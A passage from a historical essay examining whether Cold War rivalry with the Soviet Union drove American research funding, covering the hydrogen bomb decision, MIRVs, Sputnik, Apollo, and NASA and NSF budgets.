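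In the same report, the committee urged studies of how to make more bomb material and stronger efforts on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It did not oppose competing with the Soviet Union; the dispute was over which research was the best response to the Soviet bomb.

The AEC's five commissioners split three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Their joint memorandum to Truman warned that superbombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with putting the same effort into ordinary atomic bombs. Because a ship could deliver a bomb too heavy for any aircraft, the new weapon might leave the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union. Gordon Dean, in the minority, replied that renouncing the weapon would hand the Soviet Union a possible monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to try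 secret diplomacy first and build the bomb if it failed. According to York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, some advocates went further and said that a country without the bomb would become a second-class power. Like the concern about Western Europe, this argument did not depend on how much area the bomb could destroy.

In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman (1950) announced that work on the bomb would continue so that the country could defend itself against "any possible aggressor". In a letter to Lilienthal that day, he ordered the AEC to find out whether the weapon was feasible and left the AEC and the Defense Department to settle the scale and pace of the work. In another directive that day, reproduced in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, he ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible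 Soviet hydrogen bomb.

Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", although History Today doubts that he seriously considered refusing. McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was also pressing for a crash programme. But the hydrogen bomb's supporters, notably the physicist Edward Teller, had wanted it for years without winning a major programme until the Soviet test. Their success after the test is stronger evidence that rivalry mattered than the reasons anyone gave.

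The race lasted only a few years. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955. York, a physicist and Livermore's first director, later judged Oppenheimer's committee basically correct. We cannot know whether restraint would have worked, because neither government ever asked the other to hold back, as the New York Review of Books notes. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness.

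### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to its own target. The extra warheads can overwhelm a missile defence with limited interceptors, and they can also destroy more targets. The American MIRV programme is the closest test of the rivalry account in these files, because estimates of Soviet missile defences rose and fell during the programme.

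Americans worried about Soviet missile defences well before any existed. In early 1958 a Defense Department committee proposed several countermeasures, including multiple warheads to exhaust an enemy's interceptors. The Air Force's work on decoys and other penetration aids sped up in 1961, alongside new estimates of Soviet defences, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. Those estimates drew heavily on American technology, so the United States was partly responding to its own capabilities. Buchonnet quotes the president's science advisers, who explained in 1961 that they had too little intelligence on the Soviet system and had assumed it could do what America's own Nike-Zeus could.

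Engineers worked out the MIRV idea in 1962. In 1963 Soviet defences began to look weak, and the work slowed. Buchonnet's dates are consistent with this. The Air Force finished one design phase of its new warhead in April 1963 but did not get authority for the next until June 1964. However, he blames the programme's delays partly on Air Force officers who did not want to exchange one large explosion for several small ones. The timing fits the rivalry account, but internal disagreement could also explain the slowdown.

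The Defense Department chose MIRVs for its Minuteman missiles in 1964 and authorised development the next year. By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow and a second system, known as Tallinn, whose purpose American analysts could not determine. For the 1968 budget, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended $3.2 billion over five years for Poseidon, a submarine missile with MIRVs, and $3.6 billion for a Minuteman force that would include 400 missiles with MIRVs.

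Further intelligence showed that the Tallinn system was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation, according to the Department of State's *Summary*. Similar intelligence had preceded a slowdown in 1963, but the programme kept its pace in 1967.

McNamara's figures help explain the difference. He expected the Moscow system to have 16 to 32 launchers in 1967 or 1968, but he was planning against a $25 billion defence with more than 4,000 reliable interceptors that the Soviet Union might have by 1972. His worst case, which he called unlikely but possible, added accurate Soviet MIRVs, of which the United States had seen no sign. A report that Soviet defences were poor at the time could not refute a forecast of what they might become. An undated paper in the National Security Archive, from about the same period, likewise found the American deterrent safe for the next five years or so,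 but treated MIRVs as the main way to keep it safe into the 1970s.

Planning for a possible rival can be sensible when a missile takes most of a decade to build. McNamara also expected the Soviet Union to have between 660 and 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1971, up from about 340 in 1966, while the American total barely grew. Koubi's model predicts that a leader will put in more effort when its lead shrinks like this. But an explanation in which any future defence justifies MIRVs predicts the same budget whatever the Soviet Union does, so it is hard to distinguish from an explanation based on momentum.

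*The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, rejects the view that missile defence drove the development of MIRV. It relies on testimony from two officials who might have been expected to say the opposite. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than missiles and had split the payload to cover them. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, testified in 1969 that Congress had begun paying for MIRVs before anyone knew about Moscow's missile defence system.

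Laird's dates are weaker evidence than he suggested, since officials had been preparing for Soviet defences since 1958 without having seen any. Foster's explanation also involves rivalry with the Soviet Union, because the targets were mostly Soviet and the list was growing as the Soviet Union built and hardened military sites. But it implies a different kind of rivalry. An American government that wanted to hit every Soviet silo would have needed more warheads even if the Soviet Union had never built an interceptor.

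Domestic arguments mattered too. McNamara wanted to hold the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles and avoid buying a large missile defence, while the military chiefs pressed him for more of both. MIRVs let him cover more targets without more missiles, and he could cite them as proof that attackers would always overwhelm a defence. The chiefs had at first preferred a single large warhead, and civilians reportedly had to persuade them to accept MIRVs, so the pressure for new weapons did not come only from the military.

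York went further in 1972 and doubted that any administrative decision could have stopped MIRVs. Too many lines of work were leading towards them, including an upper rocket stage for launching several satellites at once. The case study argues instead that technology only makes a weapon possible, and people must still have a reason to build it. The Soviet Union, for example, had released a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite in its early Venus probes, but did not deploy MIRVs until 1975.

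Buchonnet thought the United States would probably have adopted MIRVs for either reason alone, to beat defences or to hit more targets. In 1972 a treaty limiting missile defences removed most of the first reason. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised the government on weapons, recalled, "We did not really consider giving them up." Arms Control Wonk (2016) attributes this mainly to a wish for freedom of action, and points out that verification was not the obstacle because outsiders could have monitored a ban on flight tests. But Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, had been in service since 1970, and it is harder to abandon a finished weapon than to stop a study. According to another paper in the National Security Archive, officials in 1966 had expected MIRVs to raise the number of American missile warheads from 1,400 to more than 4,000 by 1972 without more launchers.

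Soviet defences, real and imagined, convincingly explain the surge of 1961 and plausibly explain the pause of 1963. By 1967 the programme had budgets, contractors and a second military purpose, and news about Soviet defences no longer changed its course.

### Weapons agencies and open physics

The agencies that built nuclear weapons also paid for physics research that was not aimed at weapons. Congress argued until 1950 over the civilian research foundation that Vannevar Bush had proposed. The Navy created the Office of Naval Research in 1946, and by 1949 it was supporting about 1,200 projects at some 200 universities. Most of its academic researchers could choose their own questions and publish their results. In 1949, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission together supplied more than 90% of federal funding for physical science at American universities.

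The AEC had at first hesitated to support basic research. In 1947 its research director, James Fisk, warned that it should do so only with great caution, according to Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*. In 1948 the AEC approved two particle accelerators, one at Brookhaven in New York and one at Berkeley in California. Physicists discovered the antiproton at Berkeley in 1955. In 1961 Congress authorised $114 million through the AEC for a two-mile accelerator at Stanford.

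The armed services paid for open physics research partly to keep a supply of trained physicists who were on good terms with the government. Academic physicists had built radar and the atomic bomb, and the services wanted to be able to call on such people again, even if discoveries like the antiproton were not needed to fight the Soviet Union. Rivalry could therefore raise spending on a subject in which the Soviet Union was not ahead, and whose results Soviet physicists could read. It also made physics dependent on sponsors with other priorities, which became a problem when physics funding fell in later decades.

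A civilian agency might have paid for some of this work. The NSF received only $3.5 million in its first full year, which suggests that Congress had little interest in funding physics without a military sponsor. But Congress may also have kept the NSF small because the Navy and the AEC were already paying for physics research.

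## Records of decisions after Sputnik and on the Moon landing

By 1957 the armed services were cutting back the open research they had supported since the war. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, reports that Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, cut the Pentagon's support for basic research by 10% early that year, and that the Air Force and Navy were preparing to cancel 600 research projects. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the government's Science Advisory Committee that year, appealed to the White House and got sympathy but no money.

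Wilson was trying to control the cost of defence as a whole. Spending had overshot its $36 billion goal for fiscal 1957 by about $2.4 billion and was heading for $42 billion a year. TIME's *The Squeeze* reported that, to hold the next year to $38 billion, he slowed production of the B-52 bomber, cut overtime at defence plants and scrapped the Navaho, a long-range missile that still needed $1 billion of work. By August the Pentagon had two types of intermediate-range missile and planned to order only a few more of them, for testing, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

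The American satellite had no special priority for funding either. The United States had promised to launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that began in July 1957. In May 1957, Wilson told the National Security Council that the satellite was pure research and that his department could not call it vital to national security, according to the minutes in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 322d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

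In the week of 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Defense Department ordered another sharp cut in overtime and reduced its payments to Air Force contractors, according to TIME's *Bumping the Ceiling*. The increases that followed were therefore more than existing plans that Sputnik made easier to announce. But the cuts had interrupted a much longer rise. Before Sputnik, American spending on missiles had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

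### What Congress paid for

The mood in Washington changed within weeks. TIME's *Turnabout* reported that Senator Styles Bridges, a Republican known for guarding the budget, left a meeting with Eisenhower saying that defence might cost $2 billion more than the planned $38 billion. On 23 January 1958 the House voted 388 to 0 for extra missile funding, according to Voteview's *85th Congress > House > Vote 104*. The Press' *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles* (1958) quoted another Republican senator, Gordon Allott, predicting that Congress would provide "more money for defence than can be spent intelligently".

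Rivalry raised total spending and also moved money towards new technology. The new money did not reverse all of the summer's cuts, and the Navaho stayed cancelled. In November 1957 the Pentagon still planned to shrink the Army from 998,000 people to 850,000 and to cut the number of bomber wings from 50 to 43, with missiles partly replacing the lost bombers, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 345th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

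The United States created two new agencies after Sputnik. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to lead the space programme and to pursue technology well beyond immediate military needs. ARPA began with about $520 million. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency, on 29 July, and it opened on 1 October, according to NASA. Congress gave it about $331 million for its first fiscal year and about $960 million for fiscal 1961, so its budget had nearly tripled before any president proposed landing on the Moon.

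Eisenhower kept human spaceflight away from the military. In the summer of 1958, ARPA's director told the Air Force to expect no more than $50 million for its plan to put a man in orbit, because the president and his advisers saw no valid military role in human spaceflight (*Birth of NASA*). Civilian planners were already working on their own version for about $40 million.

The National Defense Education Act became law on 2 September 1958 and provided about $1 billion of federal spending on education. The historian Kaiser (2012) calculates in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that it immediately raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70%, by comparing the 1,750 new fellowships a year with the 2,500 doctorates that American universities were awarding each year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. But the National Science Foundation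 reported that only 28% of the first 1,000 fellowships went to physical science and mathematics, and 18% to biology. The effect on physics was therefore probably much smaller than 70%, at least at first.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) gained more directly. Congress gave it $134 million for fiscal 1959, nearly $100 million more than the year before. By the NSF's account, its support for basic research rose from about $25 million to almost $65 million. Nearly half of what it committed that year, $64 million, went to training scientists and improving science teaching. The largest item was $33 million for its institutes, which mostly retrained schoolteachers. Sputnik had therefore led Congress to pay for biology and better physics lessons. This spending fits the rivalry account less well than spending on missiles does, because if rivalry alone had determined which subjects got funded,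 the money should have gone to fields with military or prestige value. To explain the choice, we have to look at who was asking for the money.

### Eisenhower and his advisers

Eisenhower did not think he was in a race with the Soviet Union. Four days after Sputnik's launch, his Deputy Secretary of Defense told him that the Army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit at least a year earlier. Eisenhower had given the job to a separate Navy project, Vanguard, so that scientists could share the results openly and the satellite would not delay the missiles. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed that "we cannot constantly change our program with every action by the Russians", according to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (Cornell University Press).

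The pressure came partly from the Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had asked to study shelters against nuclear attack. A month after Sputnik, it went far beyond that task and recommended spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year on defence, including an increase in the first batch of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Eisenhower thought spending on that scale would damage the economy. He told his officials he did not want to spend money to satisfy public opinion, but then accepted an increase of about $2 billion. His approval rating had fallen from 79% in January to 57% in November, though a weak economy and the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock had also hurt him.

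In the formal models, a government reacts to its rival because its leader cares about the gap. After Sputnik, Eisenhower thought the gap was small but spent more anyway, because Congress and the newspapers thought it was large. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic and that the alarm came from politicians, journalists, the defence industry and scientists hoping for grants.

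The minutes of Eisenhower's meeting with his science advisers on 15 October are more restrained than that suggests. Rabi said the United States still had some advantages but the Soviet Union could pass it, just as America had passed Western Europe in twenty or thirty years. Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, asked the president to inspire young people to take up science. Rabi proposed a White House science adviser. James Killian, the president of MIT, said leadership was needed more than money. Three weeks later Eisenhower gave Killian the new post.

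Elsewhere, the scientists were more openly opportunistic. Kaiser reports that Rabi urged Eisenhower to use Sputnik as a pretext for training more scientists, and that the director of the American Institute of Physics told colleagues they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion. Eisenhower wondered aloud whether the alarm could be put to good use. Before the launch, his officials had begun to plan more support for mathematics and science teaching, because a bill to build classrooms would have failed over desegregation. Kaiser quotes a historian of the education act who calls the Sputnik scare a "Trojan horse".

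The scientists may still have been right about the value of basic research, and Eisenhower did not resent their lobbying. Shortly before he died, he told Killian that they were one of the few groups in Washington who seemed to be there for the country's sake and not their own. But Rabi had asked for the same research money early in 1957, before Sputnik, and had not received it. As with the hydrogen bomb, people who had wanted a programme for some time got it after a Soviet success. Rivalry explains the timing and amount of the funding well, but how the money was spent depended heavily on what people had already asked for.

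### The missile gap and the manpower gap

Sputnik worried Americans mainly because a rocket that could lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Gaither Committee warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap".

Since 1956, however, American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union. Their pictures showed a missile programme still in early testing, with no preparations for deployment. The Soviet rocket was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make light warheads and instruments. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that his country had then "lagged significantly behind the US in both warheads and missiles". Eisenhower could have calmed much of the alarm by releasing the photographs, and his director of intelligence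 advised him to tell the public about the flights. He refused because he did not want to lose the flights. The photographs were also inconclusive, because each flight covered a strip only 125 miles wide and there could have been missiles elsewhere. American officials did not learn until 1961 that the United States had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union.

The supposed gap in trained people is stranger, because the evidence against it was never secret. In the 1950s two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, wrote long studies of Soviet technical education. The CIA secretly funded both their research centres. DeWitt's tables seemed to show the Soviet Union producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States. Both men warned against taking such comparisons at face value, and Korol would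 not print the two countries' figures side by side. Soviet and American degrees differed, standards varied, and many Soviet students took correspondence courses with no laboratory work.

Officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission repeated the ratio without the warnings, and newspapers put it in headlines before Sputnik. After the launch, the physicist Hans Bethe used it in radio talks without knowing where it came from. When Kaiser checked DeWitt's tables, he found that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, with science and mathematics left out. When he counted engineering, science and mathematics instead, the Soviet advantage shrank by a factor of ten. In physics, the subject people worried about most, the United States was producing twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union.

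Kaiser compares what followed to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm breeds more enthusiasm until prices no longer reflect value. American physics expanded until 1971, when 1,053 physicists registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service to compete for 53 jobs. The crash had several causes, including cuts in federal spending and doubts about military research on campus, so the false ratio doesn't fully explain it. In Britain, by contrast, there was no drive to train physicists in response to Sputnik, and the number of physics doctorates grew no faster than the number in all subjects over the following decade.

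A mistaken belief about a rival can raise a budget as much as a true one, because a government can respond only to what its members think the rival is doing. With the numbers used earlier for Richardson's equations, a country whose rival spends 5 will settle at 7.5. If its officials wrongly believe that the rival spends 10, they will spend 10. The mistake stops affecting the budget only if the people who vote the money learn of the correction and have some reason to want it. Eisenhower had the correction to the missile gap but would not publish it. Anyone could have corrected the manpower gap by reading DeWitt, but the physicists, officials and reporters using his number had little to gain from checking it. Senators also risked much less by voting for an unnecessary missile than by voting against one that turned out to be necessary.

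A test of the rivalry account should therefore compare budgets with what officials believed at the time, not with what historians later found in the archives. This comparison can mislead, because someone who already wants the money can create the belief that justifies it. In the manpower case, at least, the number came before the lobbying that followed Sputnik. DeWitt's first long report, which included cautions, appeared two years earlier, in 1955.

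### Choosing a race the United States could win

John F. Kennedy had criticised the Republicans' record on space during the 1960 election, but when NASA asked for a large budget increase early in 1961, he approved only a modest one for bigger rockets, according to American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed*. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy still hesitated over a Moon landing, which his advisers thought would cost more than $20 billion (American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*). Days after Gagarin's flight, the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba failed.

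In his *Memorandum for Vice President* of 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing there, or whether any other project "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked what it would cost, which kinds of rocket to build and whether people were working 24 hours a day, but he did not ask what anyone would learn from the projects.

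The answers depended on how far off each goal was. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's Hugh Dryden saw no chance of the United States being first with a space laboratory, because the Soviet Union already had the rockets for it, but some chance of it being first to send people around the Moon. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun wrote in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961) that the country had "an excellent chance" of winning a race to land on the Moon. Neither country could yet do this, so the Soviet lead counted for less. Kennedy was looking for a different race, as the models suggest a state will when it is well behind in a contest for prestige.

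In *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson (1961) replied on 28 April that other countries would tend to align themselves with the power they expected to win in the long run, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. He thought the United States might reach the Moon first, by 1966 or 1967. NASA wanted about $500 million more for the coming year and an average of $1 billion more a year over ten years.

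Johnson also gave reasons that did not depend on winning. He called exploring the Moon essential "whether or not we are first", because later projects would need the experience and the Soviet Union would not share its own. This argument from the need for national capability would justify a lunar programme of some size even if the Soviet Union stayed ahead, but it doesn't explain why Kennedy set a deadline. Johnson also pointed out that the United States already led in weather, communications and navigation satellites, which would be useful fairly soon. A government interested mainly in absolute gains might have put those satellites first. Kennedy told Congress on 25 May that the country should land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and said that no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind" (quoted in DPLA's *International Politics*).

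### Kennedy's argument with Webb

Eighteen months later Kennedy taped a meeting with NASA's leaders about money. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, wanted more than $400 million extra that year to bring the target date for the landing forward from October to May 1967. James Webb, the head of NASA, doubted that the money would save much time. Kennedy asked Webb whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was only one of the top priorities.

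In the John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy disagreed, saying that coming second to the Moon would be "like being second any time". He said weather satellites, communications and the study of space were all desirable but could wait. He asked why the government was spending $7 million on getting fresh water from the sea and $7 billion on space, and answered that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system". Otherwise, he said, the government should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space."

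Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* argues that this last remark referred mainly to the results of space science rather than the whole space programme. That is a fair reading. Kennedy said in the same statement that he was ready to spend "reasonable amounts" on learning about space, and he had said earlier that he would spread the work over five or ten years. In effect, he thought that knowledge justified a modest, patient programme and that any spending beyond that was for beating the Soviet Union.

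Webb wanted the goal to be pre-eminence in space generally. He warned that able people in universities and industry doubted that a landing should come first, and that he would lose their support if he said it did. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, suggested separating the science the landing needed from other science. Research on the Moon's surface had to come first, he argued, because nobody knew what it was like and the astronauts might die, but the president could give science unrelated to the landing any priority he liked. Under this rule, a race brings funding for the science it needs, and that funding can end when the race does.

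When Webb talked about scientific leadership, Kennedy brought up an example from a field with no race, the particle accelerator at Stanford. He understood that it was costing $125 million and was the best in the world. "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!" he said. Prestige depends on an audience, which is a reason to expect governments competing for prestige to favour astronauts over physicists.

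Kennedy may have overstated his case, since he knew the tape was running and was pressing an agency head who had just resisted him. His later actions were milder than his words. He neither asked Congress for the extra money nor ordered a faster schedule, and by the following summer he had publicly adopted Webb's goal of pre-eminence, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. The money would probably not have helped, since the landing craft was not ready until the summer of 1969 for technical reasons. But Kennedy could not know that, and his decision shows that there was a limit to what he would spend to improve the country's position relative to its rival. Holmes was offering him a chance, however doubtful, of gaining six months in a contest he had just described as the only justification for the programme.

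The meeting also shows that contractors wanted the space programme to move faster. McDonnell, which was building the two-man Gemini spacecraft, had engineers coming free from a fighter project and wanted to spend $25 million a month, but Webb allowed $16 million. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Moon rocket instead of 3,900. Webb turned both down and told Kennedy that the aerospace industry had more capacity than the programme could absorb. A contractor with idle engineers would have wanted the extra money regardless of what the Soviet Union was doing.

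### The offer to go together, and the Soviet decision

Kennedy twice proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing, and again in a speech to the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev showed little interest either time.

A government that cared only about beating the Soviet Union would offer to share the victory only if it expected to lose. In June 1961 the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, and a joint landing would have turned a likely defeat into a draw. By September 1963 the American position was stronger, so the second offer is better evidence that Kennedy also cared about the cost and about easing the Cold War. He had domestic reasons too. Two days before the speech, he was discussing his worries about support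 for the programme with Webb and said, "It's become a political struggle now", in a recording described in R&D World's *New tape JFK fretted moon program was tough sell* (2011). A sceptic could add that an offer carries little risk when the other side will probably refuse it. NASA's account makes the strongest claim, that Kennedy had been quietly looking for a way out since 1961, which would mean that avoiding defeat mattered more to him than reaching the Moon.

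In late 1962, when Kennedy was telling Webb that everything should be aimed at reaching the Moon before the Russians, the Soviet leadership had not committed to a landing and did not believe the Americans were serious. It did not approve a landing until August 1964, and even then it split the work between rival design bureaus. The landing went to the bureau of Sergei Korolev, who had launched Sputnik, and a flight around the Moon went to Vladimir Chelomei's. Korolev had also quarrelled over fuels with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, and had to get the engines for his Moon rocket from a bureau that specialised in aircraft.

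American officials had reason to fear a Soviet Moon landing, since the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man in orbit. But the Soviet Union did not commit to a landing until more than three years after the United States did. By then NASA's budget was close to its peak, and it was already falling when Apollo 11 landed in 1969.

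## Research budgets in the Cold War and after it ended

Memoranda can show why officials asked for research money, and budget series show how much they spent, including after the rival had fallen behind or disappeared. If research money follows the threat, American spending should have grown with the Soviet challenge of the 1950s, grown again in the early 1980s and fallen after 1991. It broadly did, but the timing is sometimes off by several years, and some of the sharpest movements in the official figures come from changes in what officials counted.

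### Federal research spending to 2000

Federally funded R&D rose from 0.71% of US GDP in 1953 to a peak of 1.86% in 1964, when the government paid for two-thirds of all American R&D. It fell to 1.04% in 1978, recovered to 1.21% in the mid-1980s and dropped to 0.66% by 2000. These figures come from *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the NSF's statistical office.

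The share had already reached 1.31% in 1957, so about half of the rise to the peak came before Sputnik could have had much effect, and Sputnik sped up an existing build-up. The exact proportion is uncertain because business-funded research also jumped in 1956, which suggests a change in the survey. The early growth is still compatible with rivalry, since it covers the years of the hydrogen bomb and the first long-range missiles.

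The Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2006, Historical Tables* separates defence research from civilian research. The dollar figures below are in billions at 2000 prices, and some shares do not sum exactly because of rounding.

| Fiscal year | Defence, % of GDP | Civilian, % of GDP | Total, % of GDP | Defence, $bn | Civilian, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 35.6 | 26.9 |
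| 1976 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 25.8 |
| 1986 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| 2000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 41.0 | 32.9 |

This series exaggerates the military response to Sputnik. Defence research appears to more than double, from $2.5 billion in fiscal 1958 to $5.4 billion in 1959, before adjusting for inflation. The NCSES figure for all federal research rose only from 1.45% to 1.57% of GDP at that point, so the budget office had probably changed its definition. Laird uses the budget office's figures when he writes that defence research grew 3.2-fold in real terms between 1957 and 1967. From 1959, after the apparent break, it grew by only about a third. The civilian increase is much harder to attribute to a change of definition, since Laird puts it at 11.5-fold over the same decade, or 4.6-fold without space.

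US spending on defence research dipped in the mid-1960s, recovered almost to its peak by 1968 and then fell by 29% in real terms by 1979. In those years the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles. Koubi's model of weapons races predicts more effort when a laggard catches up, so the fall in spending fits poorly with the rivalry account. Defenders of that account can reply that relations were improving and that the government was responding more to Soviet intentions than to Soviet weapons. That is plausible, but it is easier to reinterpret intentions afterwards than missile numbers. The Vietnam War also drew on the same defence budget.

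Relations with the Soviet Union worsened after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and US spending on defence research again rose with the threat, doubling in real terms between 1979 and 1987. Spending on civilian research fell by 29% between 1981 and 1983, but much of that fall was probably a change in accounting rather than a cut that helped pay for defence. About three-quarters of it, before adjusting for inflation, came from NASA, according to the agency figures in the Office of Management and Budget's *Historical Tables*, yet NASA's share of all federal spending stayed at 0.8%. The space shuttle had started flying in 1981, and officials had probably stopped counting much of its cost as development. The rest of the fall was mostly an actual cut in energy research.

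After the Cold War, federal spending on defence research fell from $51.5 billion in 1989 to $40.9 billion in 1995, again at 2000 prices, and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. Spending on civilian research grew by 27% between 1989 and 2000, so the fall was not part of a cut in all research, which federal deficits might have explained. Money moved away from defence when the enemy disappeared, as the rivalry account predicts, while total federal research spending fell by only 5%.

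Whether defence research returned to its old level depends on the measure. In 2000 it was 0.4% of GDP, slightly below its 1979 share, but real spending was 65% higher than in 1979 and higher even than in 1964. A country with a growing economy can keep most of a wartime research establishment while spending less of its income on it. Share of GDP is therefore the better measure of how much a government is willing to give up for research, while real spending better indicates how many laboratories and engineers it can support.

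### NASA's rise and fall

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 1.2% in 1962 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, according to the breakdown by agency in the Office of Management and Budget's *Historical Tables*. It had fallen to 2.3% in fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. It fell to 1.0% in 1975 and 0.7% in 1986.

NASA's share of the federal budget fell by 3.4 percentage points between 1966 and 1975, and 2.1 points of that fall came before anyone walked on the Moon. The Soviet Union had committed itself to a landing only in 1964, so the United States made these early cuts while its rival was competing. The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, leaves them out when it says that space lost political support after the United States won the race to the Moon, and that large budget cuts followed.

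The early decline happened partly because NASA had already designed its rockets and built its launch sites, and needed less money to use them. Other programmes were also growing. Between 1966 and 1969, the share of federal spending on health and human services doubled from 4.2% to 8.4%, as the new Medicare programme began paying for older people's treatment. The military's share also rose until 1968 because of the Vietnam War.

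NASA's leaders began closing down the Moon programme before the first landing. On 1 August 1968, when no astronaut had yet flown in an Apollo spacecraft, James Webb refused to buy parts for any Saturn V rockets beyond the 15 already on order, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. In January 1970 his successor, Thomas Paine, cancelled Apollo 20 and gave its rocket to Skylab, a small space station. NASA cancelled two more landings that September, and Apollo 17 made the last landing in December 1972.

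Paine asked Congress for $3.333 billion for fiscal 1971, over $500 million less than the year before. To reach that figure he gave up, among other things, a new electronics research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to NASA's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Apollo's budget fell by almost half, to less than $1 billion, though NASA's *Moonport* says much of this was an expected slowdown in costs. AmericaSpace's *‘A Nation of Quitters’* (2015) connects President Nixon's repeated attempts to cut NASA with his wish to leave Vietnam and settle problems at home.

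These causes explain the decline well enough without reference to the Soviet Union. The loss of a rival does more to explain why nothing replaced Apollo. Finishing development work frees money for a new project, but NASA's proposals for a Moon base won little support. In the missile programmes, where each side still feared the other, the government kept starting new projects as old ones ended.

After the surge in spending on the Moon race, NASA's budget returned to roughly its old share of federal spending but settled at a higher level in inflation-adjusted dollars. Its share was about 0.8% in 1961, before Kennedy chose the Moon, and has averaged 0.71% since the 1970s by The Planetary Society's count. In 2025 dollars, its budget rose from about $15 billion in 1961 to $70 billion in 1964, then settled at between $22 billion and $25 billion from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. NASA therefore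 kept perhaps a sixth of the increase. Dreier's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* adjusts for inflation with an index of aerospace costs, so the dollar figures roughly compare what NASA could buy.

NASA's later budgets did not follow the Cold War closely. Its funding rose by nearly half in real terms between 1986 and 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. During those years NASA was replacing the shuttle *Challenger* and planning a larger space station. By 2000 it had lost most of that increase.

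### The National Science Foundation's lasting increase

The NSF kept most of its gains. In 2018 dollars, it spent $340 million in fiscal 1958, $899 million in 1959 and $2.87 billion in 1968, according to NSF tables. Its lowest spending after that was $2.27 billion in 1982, still more than six times the 1958 figure, and by 2000 it was spending $5.6 billion. Its budget had already more than doubled in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before Sputnik, so the growth had begun for other reasons.

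NSF spending on science education, the part of its budget most closely connected with Sputnik, fell from $773 million in 1968 to $50 million in 1983, at 2018 prices. Its spending on research was higher in 1983 than in 1968. Education spending later recovered and passed its old peak in the 1990s.

The NSF never took more than 0.3% of federal spending in the 1960s, so Congress could save little by cutting it. Its research grants had no end point comparable to the Moon landing. They went to universities across the country, which, Laird argues, gained staff and students who depended on the next round. NASA also had contractors in many states, but those building Moon rockets needed someone to order more of them.

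### The boom and bust in American physics

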